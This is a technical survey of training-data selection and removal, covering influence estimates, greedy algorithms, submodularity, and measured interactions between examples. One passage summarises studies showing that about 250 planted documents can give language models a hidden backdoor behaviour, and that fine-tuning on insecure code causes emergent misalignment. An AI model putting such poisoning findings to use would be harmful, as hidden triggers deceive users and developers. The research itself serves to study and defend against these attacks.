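### What recomputing the scores can fix

The adaptive greedy algorithm refits the model after each removal and recomputes every score. In the four-point example, it removes (9, 9), finds that removing (2, 0) would now raise the slope, and removes (0, 1) instead, which gives the best possible pair. Hu and colleagues prove that the algorithm solves such cases of cancellation when the budget is two, the most influential single example belongs to the best pair, and only two examples have noisy labels. They leave larger budgets open.

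Recomputing does not solve amplification. Suppose we may remove three points from the six-point example to lower the slope. Removing (1, 4) lowers it by 0.11, slightly more than removing one copy of (3, 3). The adaptive greedy algorithm therefore removes (1, 4) first and then two of the copies, which leaves a slope of 0.18. Removing all three copies would have given a slope of −1, but the algorithm cannot undo its first pick. Hu and colleagues show that the algorithm fails in the same way whenever the best set is a cluster whose members have smaller individual effects than some example outside it.

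They also compared one-pass and adaptive selection on real data, using 50 test points in each experiment and choosing a separate set to remove for each test point.

| Dataset | Model | Training examples | Target function | Largest set removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete (strength of concrete mixes) | linear regression | 980 | predicted strength | 100 |
| Waveform (synthetic signals in two classes) | logistic regression | 3,204 | log-odds of the correct class | 100 |
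| MNIST (handwritten digits) | small neural network | 5,000 | log-odds of the correct class | 50 |

The one-pass method used exact individual effects for Concrete and influence functions for the other two datasets. In all three experiments, the adaptive algorithm had a larger average effect than the one-pass method and won on more test points.

In the MNIST experiment, Hu and colleagues averaged over five networks with different seeds to reduce the noise from training. To save time, they removed five images at a time and continued training from the previous weights instead of starting again, but the experiment still took about 28 hours. The adaptive algorithm kept its advantage when they repeated the experiment with other seeds, although the margin varied.

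These results show that recomputing the scores helps, but there were too many possible sets to try them all, so it is unclear how close either method came to the best one. A test on synthetic data shows more clearly when recomputing helps. Hu and colleagues planted two clusters of 50 points each that pulled the fit in opposite directions. The two methods did about equally well for sets of up to 50 points, and the adaptive algorithm did clearly better for larger sets.

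### What Hu and colleagues claim about submodularity

If the effect of removal were monotone and submodular, the 1978 theorem would guarantee the adaptive greedy algorithm 63% of the best result. Hu and colleagues examine submodularity for a second-order approximation in linear regression, which adds interactions between pairs of examples to the influence estimates:

Q(S) = Σ vᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ,

where the first sum runs over the examples in S and the second over pairs of them. Q is submodular only if bᵢⱼ + bⱼᵢ is zero or negative for every pair of different examples in the training set. If the residuals are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of this is at most (1/2)^(n/2) for an even number n of examples. With 20 examples, it is already below one in a thousand.

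They show that the second-order approximation is generally not submodular. They infer, but do not prove, that for typical datasets the actual effect is "unlikely to be submodular either", because the second-order approximation is closer to it than the first-order one is.

Their formula for duplicates does give exact counterexamples to submodularity, though. If removing one of two identical examples raises the target function and the examples have positive leverage, removing both raises it by more than twice as much. Diminishing returns to adding data would produce these same increasing returns to removal, so the counterexamples are not evidence against diminishing returns to adding data.

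### How often the approximations fail

In *Approximations to Worst-Case Data Dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) ask an easier question than Hu and colleagues. A method has to find a set of less than 1% of the data whose removal reverses the sign of a regression coefficient, but not necessarily the most influential set. The method fails if such a set exists but the sign stays the same after refitting without the observations it selected.

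A single outlier can make influence scores fail this test. Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 points around a line with slope −1 and added one point at x = y = 1,000,000, which changed the fitted slope to nearly +1. The fitted line passes very close to the outlier, so the outlier's residual is tiny and its influence score is close to zero. The method of Broderick and colleagues dropped an ordinary point instead of the outlier. Using scores that include the leverage factor identified the outlier.

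Both kinds of one-pass score failed when 1,000 points followed a slope of about −1 but a distant cluster of ten outliers made the overall slope 0.52. Dropping any one of the ten has little effect while the other nine remain. This is a form of amplification that statisticians call masking. Both methods that recomputed their scores found exactly the ten outliers.

The same failure occurred in real data. In a dataset of 65,539 mouse brain cells, dropping 172 cells reversed the estimated relation between the activity of two genes. The recomputing methods found these 172 cells, but the one-pass methods did not reverse the relation even when allowed to drop 656. In a deliberately thinned sample of 340 house sales, the relation between pool size and price depended on three houses, and the one-pass methods also failed to detect this.

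The greedy algorithm that recomputes exact individual effects was the only method that never failed on the synthetic and real datasets. On a simulated dataset with 75,000 observations and 50 variables, it took 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for one pass of influence scores and about an hour for a method based on mathematical programming. These times depend on a shortcut for linear regression that avoids refitting the model for every candidate. Neural networks have no exact equivalent.

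This good record is compatible with the proof that the greedy algorithm can fail under amplification. In the six-point example, it fails to reverse the sign with three removals but succeeds with a fourth. An analyst checking whether a result is fragile may not mind the extra removal. However, Huang and colleagues describe artificial datasets on which the greedy algorithm fails their test.

### Removing text from language models

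Recent experiments on language models also show how substitutes can hide the effect of removing data. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could reproduce exactly when given the first. They removed those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed about 40% of the passages. When they also removed text that partly overlapped with the passages, the new models completed only about 1%.

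Many of the surviving passages had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data. Others were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the exact text. The experiment is consistent with the idea that removing one copy has little effect while others remain. But the broader filter also removed much more text, so the two percentages do not measure how fast the returns to removal increase.

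Facts are harder to remove, because a model can learn them from text that never states them outright. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) retrained early checkpoints of OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data, on edited versions of the text that originally came next. They targeted facts that the original models had learned while training on that text, such as the capital of France.

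| Documents replaced | Share of the text's documents | Accuracy on the targeted facts |
|---|---|---|
| those that mention both parts of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris" | 0.5–4.7% | fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above always giving the most common answer |
| those that mention either part | 17–44% | showed no sign of learning |

Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the edits did not simply damage the models. The facts that survived the narrower edit had another source, perhaps documents that mention only one of the two names, or earlier training. Nadkarni and colleagues also did the opposite, moving documents that mention both names from the following stretch into the current one. This helped the models learn some facts earlier, but not all of them, so these documents were not always enough to teach a fact.

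Complementary data can make removal much easier. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examines email addresses that a model memorized only with the help of other text containing parts of them, such as the owner's name. The researchers found 177 such addresses across 30 checkpoints and five seeds. After they removed the overlapping text from the latest batch and retrained, the models no longer reproduced 167 of them. If memorization needs both the address and the supporting text, removing either is enough to prevent it, as with a definition and its theorem.

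Selecting documents by individual score can also work when the influential examples are few and easy to identify. *DATE-LM* (2025) tests this with training data that contain planted errors, such as replacing Italy with Canada. Models repeated the errors less often after retraining without the ten highest-scoring examples for each altered name, and data attribution methods reduced the errors more than simpler baselines did.

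None of these experiments compares removing two groups of documents separately with removing the same two together. That would require at least four models: one trained on everything, two that each leave out one group, and one that leaves out both. Measuring the effect of even a single passage takes great care. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) measures it with pairs of training runs that are identical until step 200 of 9,536, when one run receives a 194-token passage in one of the 256 rows of its batch. It uses eight random seeds because a passage's effect may differ between runs.

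## How examples and sources interact when they are added

Researchers can test two premises of the greedy guarantee, monotonicity and diminishing returns, by training models on sets of different sizes. The smallest useful test takes two examples, i and j. As before, let u(S) be the improvement from training on S, so that u(∅) = 0. Then

interaction of i and j = u({i, j}) − u({i}) − u({j}).

Two examples are redundant if their interaction is negative and complementary if it is positive. A single pair with a reliably positive interaction rules out submodularity. Negative interactions do not prove submodularity, because two examples can be redundant on their own but complementary once a third is in the set.

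### Measured pairs

Zhang and colleagues measured interactions in a pilot pool of 40 examples, ten each from collections of general instructions, school mathematics, programming problems and science questions. They define u as the relative fall in loss on held-out examples, averaged over the four domains. They trained three language models on each example alone and on about 120 pairs, 60 of which combined two domains.

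| Model | Parameters | Cross-domain pairs with a positive interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion | 0 of 60 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 0 of 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 38 of 60 |

If these measurements are right, diminishing returns therefore fail for the largest model. For the two smaller models, the cross-domain pairs give no evidence against diminishing returns. Complementarity may need a model with enough capacity to use one skill in learning another. The comparison between the two Qwen models supports this better than the comparison with Pythia, because the researchers trained both Qwen models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but updated all of Pythia's weights.

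Whether a pair is complementary depends as much on the target function as on the model. For Qwen3-1.7B, all 60 pairs were complementary on the programming test, but none were complementary on the average of the four tests. For Qwen3-8B, 70% to 77% of pairs were complementary on instructions, mathematics and programming, but only 43% were on science questions.

By itself, 38 in 60 is not strong evidence. Sixty coin flips give 38 or more heads about 3% of the time, and the researchers chose the pairs strategically instead of drawing them at random. The interactions were also small, averaging about 0.001 over the four tests, while a random set of five examples improved the model by 0.143, or about 0.03 per example. When Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 pairs with four seeds, their summary measure of complementarity had a standard deviation of almost half its mean.

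The way a developer combines several tests into one score can also create complementarity. Suppose one document adds 10 points in mathematics and nothing in programming, another does the reverse, and the developer scores a model by its weaker subject. Either document alone adds nothing to the score, but the two together add 10 points, even though neither changes what the model learns from the other. Averaging cannot create complementarity in this way, because if every test shows diminishing returns, so does their average. Zhang and colleagues used an average, so the complementarity they found must come from at least one of the separate tests.

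### From pairs to larger sets

The main experiments used 50,000 instruction-following examples from 13 public sources, which Zhang and colleagues sorted into eight domains: mathematics, code, question answering, dialogue, reasoning, language-processing tasks, complex instructions and creative writing. They report complementarity across domains and redundancy within them for this pool, but give frequencies only for the cross-domain pairs in the pilot.

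They also trained on about 100 sets of three examples to see whether pairwise interactions explain larger sets. Adding the three separate values predicted the result with an average error of 0.014. Including the three pairwise interactions reduced the error to 0.004 and explained 90% of the variation. At this size, that leaves little variation for interactions among all three examples to explain.

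The same sum cannot work for 1,000 examples. A set of 1,000 drawn equally from eight domains contains 437,500 cross-domain pairs. If each pair had the pilot's average interaction of 0.001, together they would add more than 400 to u, which is a relative fall in loss and cannot exceed 1. So as the set grows, complementarity between pairs must weaken, or other interactions must outweigh it.

In the pilot, returns fell well before that point. This table gives the improvement in Qwen3-8B after training on 5 to 20 of the 40 examples.

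| Examples | Random | Top-k selection | Equal number from each domain | Greedy with pairwise interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.143 | 0.146 | 0.160 | 0.163 |
| 10 | 0.217 | 0.227 | 0.241 | 0.250 |
| 15 | 0.271 | 0.282 | 0.300 | 0.305 |
| 20 | 0.328 | 0.317 | 0.338 | 0.331 |

The first five random examples gain 0.143, and the next five add 0.074. After that the gains level off at 0.054 and 0.057, a difference that could be noise. In the large pool, the best single example was worth about 0.02 and the best set of 1,000 was worth 0.694, only 35 times as much. So returns diminish strongly on average, even in a model where many individual pairs violate diminishing returns. The theorem requires diminishing returns for every pair, but an algorithm may still do well when the exceptions are small.

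The last column of the table shows the results of a greedy algorithm. At each step, it adds the example whose own value plus its interactions with the examples already chosen is largest. It beat top-k selection at every size, by 4% to 12%. Taking an equal number of examples from each domain, which uses no measured interactions, did nearly as well as the greedy algorithm and was better at 20 examples.

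### More data can make a model worse

Training Qwen3-8B on all 50,000 examples gave an improvement of 0.548, while training it on 1,000 well-chosen ones gave 0.694. The small set is part of the large one, so adding the remaining examples lowered u, which means u is not monotone. The difference is many times the standard deviation between seeds, which was about 0.02. A random 1,000 examples gave 0.549, so adding the other 49,000 did not improve on even a random selection.

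This depends partly on the training recipe. The full run made three passes over the data and took about 50 times as many steps as a run on 1,000 examples. A shorter run or a lower learning rate might have done better. But the greedy theorem assumes a fixed recipe, and monotonicity fails under this one.

How much this matters for the theorem depends on the budget. The proof uses monotonicity only once, when it combines the greedy set with the best set. For a budget of k, that union has fewer than 2k members, so a fall in u between 2,000 and 50,000 examples would not affect a selection of 1,000. In the range that matters, u seems nearly flat, since the best method scored 0.694 with 1,000 examples and 0.691 with 5,000.

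Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from another family, shows a clearer violation of monotonicity. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on sets of 1,000 examples that several standard methods had chosen using Qwen3-8B. The improvement in held-out loss was −0.203 with top-k selection by measured value and −0.238 with a gradient-based method. Both models were therefore worse than the one without fine-tuning, which means monotonicity failed within the budget. Zhang and colleagues' theoretical bound for a different selection method also assumes monotonicity.

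A developer might restore monotonicity by discarding harmful data before training, so that a set is worth as much as its best subset. This can destroy diminishing returns. Suppose documents A, B and V are each worth 1 alone. A conflicts with both B and V, so training on A with either one is still worth only 1, while training on B and V together is worth 2. If the developer has only A, adding V gains nothing, because the best subset is still worth 1. If the developer has A and B, adding V gains 1, because the developer can discard A and train on B and V.

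### What the mixture contributes

Zhang and colleagues compared Mixture-then-Select with a range of other methods, using each to choose 1,000 examples for Qwen3-8B from the same pool. Mixture-then-Select produced the best set. It first trains on trial mixtures to predict how many examples to take from each domain, then takes the highest-scoring examples within each domain.

| Method | How it chooses | Improvement |
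|---|---|---|
| Mixture-then-Select | learned number per domain, best individual values within each | 0.694 |
| Stratified | equal number per domain, best individual values within each | 0.666 |
| Top-k selection | best individual values in the whole pool | 0.603 |
| k-DPP | examples that differ from one another | 0.581 |
| Facility location | greedy choice of examples that represent the pool | 0.554 |
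| Random | no scores | 0.549 |
| LESS | gradients most similar to those of the target tasks | 0.548 |
| CRAIG | examples whose gradients together match the pool's | 0.452 |

The first three methods use the same individual values, so their differences come from how they combine the examples. Spreading the picks equally over the domains accounts for 0.063 of the 0.091 improvement over top-k selection, and learning the mixture adds the other 0.028. The exact size of the gain from learning the mixture is uncertain, because the equal split averages only 0.620 in a separate breakdown by domain. At budgets of 500 or fewer, the equal split did as well as the learned mixture or slightly better.

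These results could arise even if the domains did not complement each other. If each domain had diminishing returns and no effect on the others, spreading the budget would still beat taking every example from the domain with the highest individual scores. A learned mixture would also still beat an equal one if returns fell faster in some domains than in others. The learned mixture provides better evidence of transfer between domains. Mixture-then-Select took most of its examples from dialogue, creative writing and question answering, while top-k selection favoured mathematics and language-processing tasks. Yet the model trained on the learned mixture improved more in mathematics (0.766 compared with 0.646).

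The learned mixture's advantage also depends on how much of the model the training can change. Zhang and colleagues found that it tied with the equal split when they used the smallest set of added weights they tried. The gap grew to 0.046 with the largest set, which fits the pilot's finding that only the larger model showed complementarity on average.

A second experiment treats selection as a purchase. Sellers offer 15 bundles of 50 examples, divided among mathematics, code and general question answering. Each source has a random price, and the buyer can spend 15%, 20% or 25% of the bundles' total price. One buyer measures each source separately and adds up the values, while the other uses Mixture-then-Select. Averaged over ten sets of prices and the three budgets, the additive buyer's data improved Llama-3.2-3B by 0.160 and the Mixture-then-Select buyer's data improved it by 0.240. The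 best of 50 shortlisted purchases would have improved it by 0.244.

In at least eight of the ten sets of prices, the additive buyer got a worse model at the largest budget than at the smallest. In one set, the improvement fell from 0.178 to 0.089. A buyer who adds up separate values tends to spend extra money on more of whatever data looked cheapest relative to its value, and here the extra data made the model worse.

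### A pairwise term for influence functions

Measuring interactions by training takes at least one run per pair, and a pool of 50,000 examples has more than a billion pairs. Heo and colleagues estimate the interactions from gradients. An ordinary influence function makes two linear approximations, one for how an added example shifts the model's weights and one for how the target function responds to that shift. Their method keeps the linear estimate of the shift but adds a second-order term to the estimate of the response.

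Let sᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i and H is the Hessian of the training loss. Adding i to N training examples shifts the weights by about −sᵢ/N. Let K be the Hessian of the target function φ. The estimated change in φ from adding a set S is then

−(1/N) · Σ ∇φᵀsᵢ + (1/2N²) · Σ sᵢᵀK sⱼ.

The first sum is the usual additive estimate. The second runs over all ordered pairs in S, including each example paired with itself. We write κ(i, j) for sᵢᵀK sⱼ. When φ is a loss, a positive κ means two examples are redundant, because together they lower the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative κ means they are complementary.

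The single-weight model from the section on estimation, which has ten examples of 0 and candidates of 11, shows what the extra term corrects. Suppose the target function is half the squared distance between the weight and 3, so the loss starts at 4.5.

| Candidates added | Actual fall in loss | Additive estimate | Estimate with the pairwise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.30 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 3.82 | 6.60 | 4.18 |
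| 3 | 4.39 | 9.90 | 4.46 |
| 4 | 4.49 | 13.20 | 3.52 |
| 5 | 4.28 | 16.50 | 1.38 |

After two candidates, the additive estimate exceeds the whole loss. The pairwise term corrects most of the error for up to three candidates. Beyond that, it makes the estimate too low, because it uses a shift of 1.1 for every candidate, while the real shifts shrink as the training set grows. The actual gains diminish at every step, but the fifth candidate pushes the weight too far past 3 and raises the loss. Even identical examples can therefore break monotonicity while keeping diminishing returns.

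### Why labels decide the sign

For a classifier with two classes, Heo and colleagues derive a formula for κ that shows which examples are redundant. They use logistic regression, where the model gives each example a probability p of belonging to class 1, and the true label y is 0 or 1. The gradient of the loss on an example with features x is (p − y)x. Substituting this into the definition of κ gives

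κ(a, b) = (pₐ − yₐ)(p_b − y_b) · xₐᵀM x_b, with M = H⁻¹KH⁻¹.

The factor p − y is negative for an example of class 1 and positive for an example of class 0. The product of these factors for two examples is therefore positive when their labels agree and negative when they differ. The last factor measures how similar their features are, weighted by M. Similar examples with the same label are redundant, and similar examples with different labels are complementary.

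The redundant case is familiar, since a second photograph of the same cat teaches the model little. To see the other case, suppose the model gives both examples a probability of 1/2, and that a belongs to class 1 and b to class 0. Adding both shifts the weights by

(1/2N) · H⁻¹(xₐ − x_b).

The effects of the features that the two examples share cancel, and the model learns only from the features that differ. If a shows a wolf in snow and b shows a husky in snow, the model doesn't learn to associate snow with either label, as it would have from one photograph alone.

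A complementary pair can be useless. If the two examples have identical features and opposite labels, the shift is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. The pair still counts as complementary because each example alone would have shifted the model, and the sum of those two separate effects is worse than no effect.

This formula also shows when the estimate has diminishing returns. A candidate's marginal gain is its own value minus the sum of its κ with each chosen example, divided by N². For gains never to rise as examples are added, κ must therefore be zero or positive for every pair. A training set with similar examples on both sides of a class boundary is likely to violate this condition. In three image datasets, average κ was lowest between visually similar classes and highest between images from the same class, as the formula predicts.

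### Tests of the pairwise term

To check the estimate, Heo and colleagues removed groups of similar examples and retrained. They used six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to a small image network, and tested 50 groups in each, most with 400 examples. Additive influence ranked the groups well in some cases and hardly better than chance in others. Adding the pairwise term raised the rank correlation in all six, by as much as 0.67. These experiments tested only removal. The pairwise term is the same for additions, but the error in the estimated shift may differ.

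The test of additions used the estimate to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B. A greedy algorithm chose 13,534 examples for each of seven tasks from a pool of about 270,000 instruction-following examples, updating every candidate's pairwise term after each pick. The scores are averages over five seeds.

| Selection method | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Algebra questions (AQuA) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | Average of all seven tasks |
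|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.75 | 24.65 | 75.76 | 63.00 |
| Additive influence | 19.35 | 20.63 | 76.92 | 57.31 |
| Influence with the pairwise term | 52.69 | 30.94 | 79.87 | 66.85 |
| Similarity to the task (RDS+) | 58.44 | 24.65 | 57.60 | 61.09 |

The two influence methods used the same gradients and differed only in the pairwise term, so that term accounts for the 9.5-point difference between them. This is the clearest evidence here that a selector should update its scores as the set grows. Updating adds only about 0.07 GPU-hours per task, after 31 GPU-hours of shared preparation. Selecting by similarity did better on school mathematics, perhaps because the problems in that test are so alike that training on near-copies helps most.

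A good selection does not show that the underlying effect is submodular, and Heo and colleagues claim no guarantee for their greedy algorithm. Gradients may also reveal redundancy better than complementarity. In a pool of 864 examples, Zhang and colleagues compared 3,000 measured interactions with the similarity of the examples' gradients. The rank correlation was 0.77 for pairs within a domain but only 0.02 for pairs from different domains. A predictor that used each example's measured effect on each task reached 0.79 across domains. The estimate κ also accounts for curvature, so it may do better than plain gradient similarity.

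### Pairs of documents in pretraining

Fine-tuning sets are small, and pretraining might behave differently. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, developed a method called Group-MATES that learns how web documents interact while a language model is still in pretraining. They took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on one document and then on another, and recorded how much its loss fell on a small set of reference tasks. After doing this for 80,000 pairs, they fitted a model that predicts the effect of a pair as

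effect of the first document + w · effect of the second, with w = α(1 − similarity/β).

The similarity lies between −1 and 1, and fitting adjusts α and β from starting values of 1. At those starting values, the second document counts for nothing if its learned representation matches the first's, counts in full if the two are unrelated, and counts double if they are opposites.

Yu and colleagues then selected data for two models, each trained on about 30 billion tokens, from a collection whose curators had already removed duplicates and low-quality text. Their method raised the average score on 22 tasks from 0.214 with random selection to 0.235 for a model with 412 million parameters, and from 0.295 to 0.307 for one with 1.4 billion. When they left out the interactions and scored each document separately, the smaller model reached 0.227, so interactions accounted for about a third of its improvement.

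In a short test of 100 steps, selecting by training on candidates directly produced nearly twice the gain of selecting by individual scores. Methods that only predict interactions apparently still miss much of the benefit from them.

The fitted model recognized redundant pairs well but missed many of the most complementary ones. One possible reason is that its formula multiplies the second document's separate effect, so it predicts no effect for a pair of documents that each have no effect alone. The model did recognize some milder cases of complementarity. In one such pair, the first document solves an equation using the greatest common divisor, and the second defines that term.

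### Single behaviours

The measurements so far average over many skills or test questions, which smooths out sudden changes. That smoothing is absent when someone wants to know which documents cause one particular behaviour. An obvious way to test this case is to vary the number of relevant documents and record how often the model shows the behaviour. With diminishing returns, the curve is steepest at the start, so the first 100 of 250 documents must on average produce at least 40% of the total effect.

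Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to give a model a hidden behaviour, does not seem to follow this pattern. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough for models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, which suggests that the number of relevant documents matters more than their share of the training data. With 100 documents, the behaviour did not appear reliably. This looks like a threshold, although the 100 documents may have had a partial effect.

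Emergent misalignment is a broader change, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly elsewhere. In the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. Models trained on only 500 different examples, repeated to keep the number of steps the same, showed less misalignment. Misalignment therefore increases with the number of distinct examples, but the paper tested too few dataset sizes to show whether the increase is linear.

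*Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 paper by Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues, found that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to pretraining cut a model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%. These two measurements don't show the shape of the curve between them. Returns must diminish eventually, because adding the same amount of documents again could lower the score by at most another 9 points. Every rate has such a limit, so even a response that starts with a threshold eventually flattens out, giving an S-shaped curve.

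### When two documents work only together

The greedy algorithm can fail when as few as two documents add value only if both are selected. Suppose documents A and B are each worth 0 alone and 10 together, and document C always adds 1.

| Set | Value |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 1 |
| A and B | 10 |
| A and C | 1 |
| B and C | 1 |

With a budget of two, the greedy algorithm takes C first, because it is the only document with a positive gain. Neither A nor B then adds anything, so the algorithm finishes with a value of 1, while the best pair, A and B, is worth 10. The algorithm would make the same choice if that pair were worth a million, so it cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value. More accurate measurements would not help, because every gain the algorithm used was correct.

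A larger budget helps only by chance. With three picks and only these documents, the algorithm would select all of them. In a pool with thousands of other documents that are worth 0 alone, nothing distinguishes A or B from the rest, and the algorithm will select any other documents like C first.

Testing every pair would find A and B, but a pool of 10,000 documents has about 50 million pairs. Datamodels take less computation because they estimate average effects over random subsets. A random half of the pool contains B half the time, so the average effect of A is 5. The average effect of B is also 5, and that of C is 1. Top-k selection with these averages picks A and B, but the greedy algorithm with exact gains does not.

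This works less well as more documents are needed to produce an effect. If ten documents produce an effect of 10 only when all are present, each one matters only when the other nine are also there. Those nine appear together in a random half of the pool once in 512 cases, so each document has an average effect of about 0.02 and ranks far below C.

### Adding up many thresholds

A developer who cares about many behaviours may see diminishing returns overall even if each behaviour has a threshold. Suppose that 100 behaviours depend on the same kind of document, and that each appears once the training set contains a certain number of those documents. The nth document adds the behaviours whose threshold is exactly n. The total number of behaviours therefore has diminishing returns exactly when the number with threshold n never rises as n increases.

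| Documents | New behaviours, case 1 | Total, case 1 | New behaviours, case 2 | Total, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | 20 | 90 | 40 | 90 |
| 4 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

In case 1, easy behaviours are the most common and returns diminish from the start. In case 2, most behaviours have an intermediate threshold, so the second document adds four times as much as the first. With many behaviours and finely spaced thresholds, the same condition is that the density of thresholds never rises. Random thresholds in a social network are similar. A uniform density is flat, so it just meets the condition, while fixed thresholds fail it.

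The argument also applies to one behaviour over many training runs. If the threshold varies with the random seed, the share of runs that show the behaviour after n documents is the share whose threshold is n or less. Averaging over seeds gives diminishing returns only if low thresholds are at least as common as higher ones. If thresholds cluster around a typical number, as the poisoning result suggests, the share of runs follows an S-shaped curve as n grows.

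Documents can differ in strength, with each contributing its own fixed amount and a behaviour appearing when the total reaches its threshold. The number of behaviours is still submodular if the density of thresholds never rises, but only when every document counts towards every threshold. If each behaviour instead needs its own pair of documents, as with A and B, the total over a thousand such behaviours has increasing returns, and a greedy algorithm that starts with no documents gains nothing from adding any single one.

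## Guarantees when diminishing returns hold only in part

The 1978 theorem assumes diminishing returns, and a single complementary pair of training examples violates that assumption. *Submodular meets Spectral* (Das and Kempe, 2011) replaces this yes-or-no condition with a number that measures how far a function departs from diminishing returns, and the greedy algorithm's guarantee depends on that number.

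### The submodularity ratio

Suppose the set L is already chosen and S is a set of at most k other elements. We can add the members of S to L one at a time, each to L alone, or all together. The ratio of the two results is

(the sum of f(L ∪ {v}) − f(L) over all v in S) / (f(L ∪ S) − f(L)).

With diminishing returns, this ratio is always at least 1. The submodularity ratio γ is its smallest value over all such S and all L within the greedy algorithm's final set. For example, if a theorem is worth 1 alone, its definition is worth 0 alone, and the two together are worth 2, the ratio for that pair is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2.

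In the proof of the greedy theorem, γ changes only line 3. The gains that the members of S* would make separately no longer have to add up to their joint gain, but they do add up to at least γ times that gain. The four lines then give

f(S*) − f(Sᵢ) ≤ (k/γ) · (f(Sᵢ₊₁) − f(Sᵢ)).

Each pick closes at least γ/k of the remaining gap instead of 1/k, so after k picks at most (1 − γ/k)^k of the initial gap is left. For γ between 0 and 1, the greedy algorithm therefore reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value.

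The rest of the proof is unchanged, so f must still be a monotone set function and the gains must still be accurate. If each pick has only a fraction α of the largest available gain, the guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−αγ). If the estimates are within 10% of the true gains (α of about 0.82) and γ = 0.5, the guarantee is 34% of the optimal value.

A single pair of documents that are useful only together makes γ zero. The earlier documents A and B are each worth 0 alone but are worth 10 together, so the ratio is 0/10 and the guarantee is 1 − e⁰ = 0.

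### Curvature

Curvature measures how much an element's gain can shrink. For a monotone submodular function on a pool V, it is

c = 1 − the smallest value of (f(V) − f(V∖{v})) / f({v}) over all v.

The fraction compares v's gain when it joins everything else with its gain when it joins the empty set. In the report's first coverage example, A still adds 2 of its 4 facts when it joins the others, B adds 1 of its 3, and C adds both of its 2. B loses the largest share of its gain, so c = 2/3.

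Conforti and Cornuéjols proved in 1984 that the greedy algorithm reaches at least (1 − e^(−c))/c of the best value for such functions. This guarantee is 73% for the coverage example and 78.7% for c = 0.5, and it rises to 100% as c approaches 0, where the function is additive. If the data contains duplicates and a second copy of any document adds nothing, c is 1 and the guarantee is the usual 63%.

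*Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (Bian, Buhmann and colleagues, 2017) combines the two measures. It extends curvature to monotone functions that are not submodular, defining it so that an element always keeps at least a share 1 − c of its gain as other elements join the set. The guarantee is then (1 − e^(−cγ))/c, which approaches γ as c approaches 0.

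| Submodularity ratio | c = 1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.632 | 0.787 | 1 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.442 | 0.5 |
| γ = 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.1 |

Low curvature improves the guarantee a good deal when γ is 1 but hardly at all when γ is 0.1. Bian and colleagues also construct functions, for every c and every positive γ, on which the greedy algorithm does exactly as badly as their theorem allows, so nobody can prove a better guarantee for it from c and γ alone.

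### Cheaper versions of greedy

Lazy evaluation is not safe when γ is below 1, but random sampling still has a guarantee. *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (Khanna, Elenberg and colleagues, 2017) analyses a version of greedy that tests only (n/k) · ln(1/δ) random candidates at each pick. On average, it reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) − δ of the best value. With δ = 0.1, choosing 100 examples from 10,000 takes about 23,100 evaluations, compared with 995,050 for standard greedy.

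Selecting in a single pass over the data is much harder. *Streaming Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Dimakis and colleagues, 2017) studies a function that we can describe with definitions and theorems. A set with u definitions and v theorems has a value equal to the smaller of 2u + 1 and 2v, which gives γ = 0.5. If the definitions all arrive first, mixed with many useless documents, an algorithm can't tell the two apart until a theorem appears. By then, an algorithm with limited memory will have discarded most of the definitions. Elenberg and colleagues prove that no such algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best value in the worst-case order. Their own algorithm has a guarantee for random orders, but at γ = 0.5 it is only about 0.3% of the best value.

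### When γ can be bounded

Das and Kempe developed the submodularity ratio for choosing features in linear regression. The value of a set of features is R², the share of the target's variance that the best linear combination of those features explains. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9 and the target is the difference between them. Each feature alone explains 5% of the variance and the two together explain all of it, so the ratio is 0.1.

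Das and Kempe prove that γ is at least the smallest eigenvalue of any correlation matrix of 2k features. For two features with correlation r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r, so the bound in this example is 0.1, which is exact. But the eigenvalues depend only on the features, so the bound is still 0.1 when the target is the sum of the features, even though each feature alone then explains 95% of the target's variance and the ratio is 1.9. In Das and Kempe's experiments, the matrices had eigenvalues close to zero but γ was much larger, which helps to explain why greedy selection had worked well on strongly correlated features.

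They also prove a guarantee for top-k selection of γ divided by the largest eigenvalue that any correlation matrix of k features has. If k features are nearly identical, that eigenvalue is close to k, so the guarantee can fall to about γ/k. Redundancy alone does not weaken the greedy guarantee in this way.

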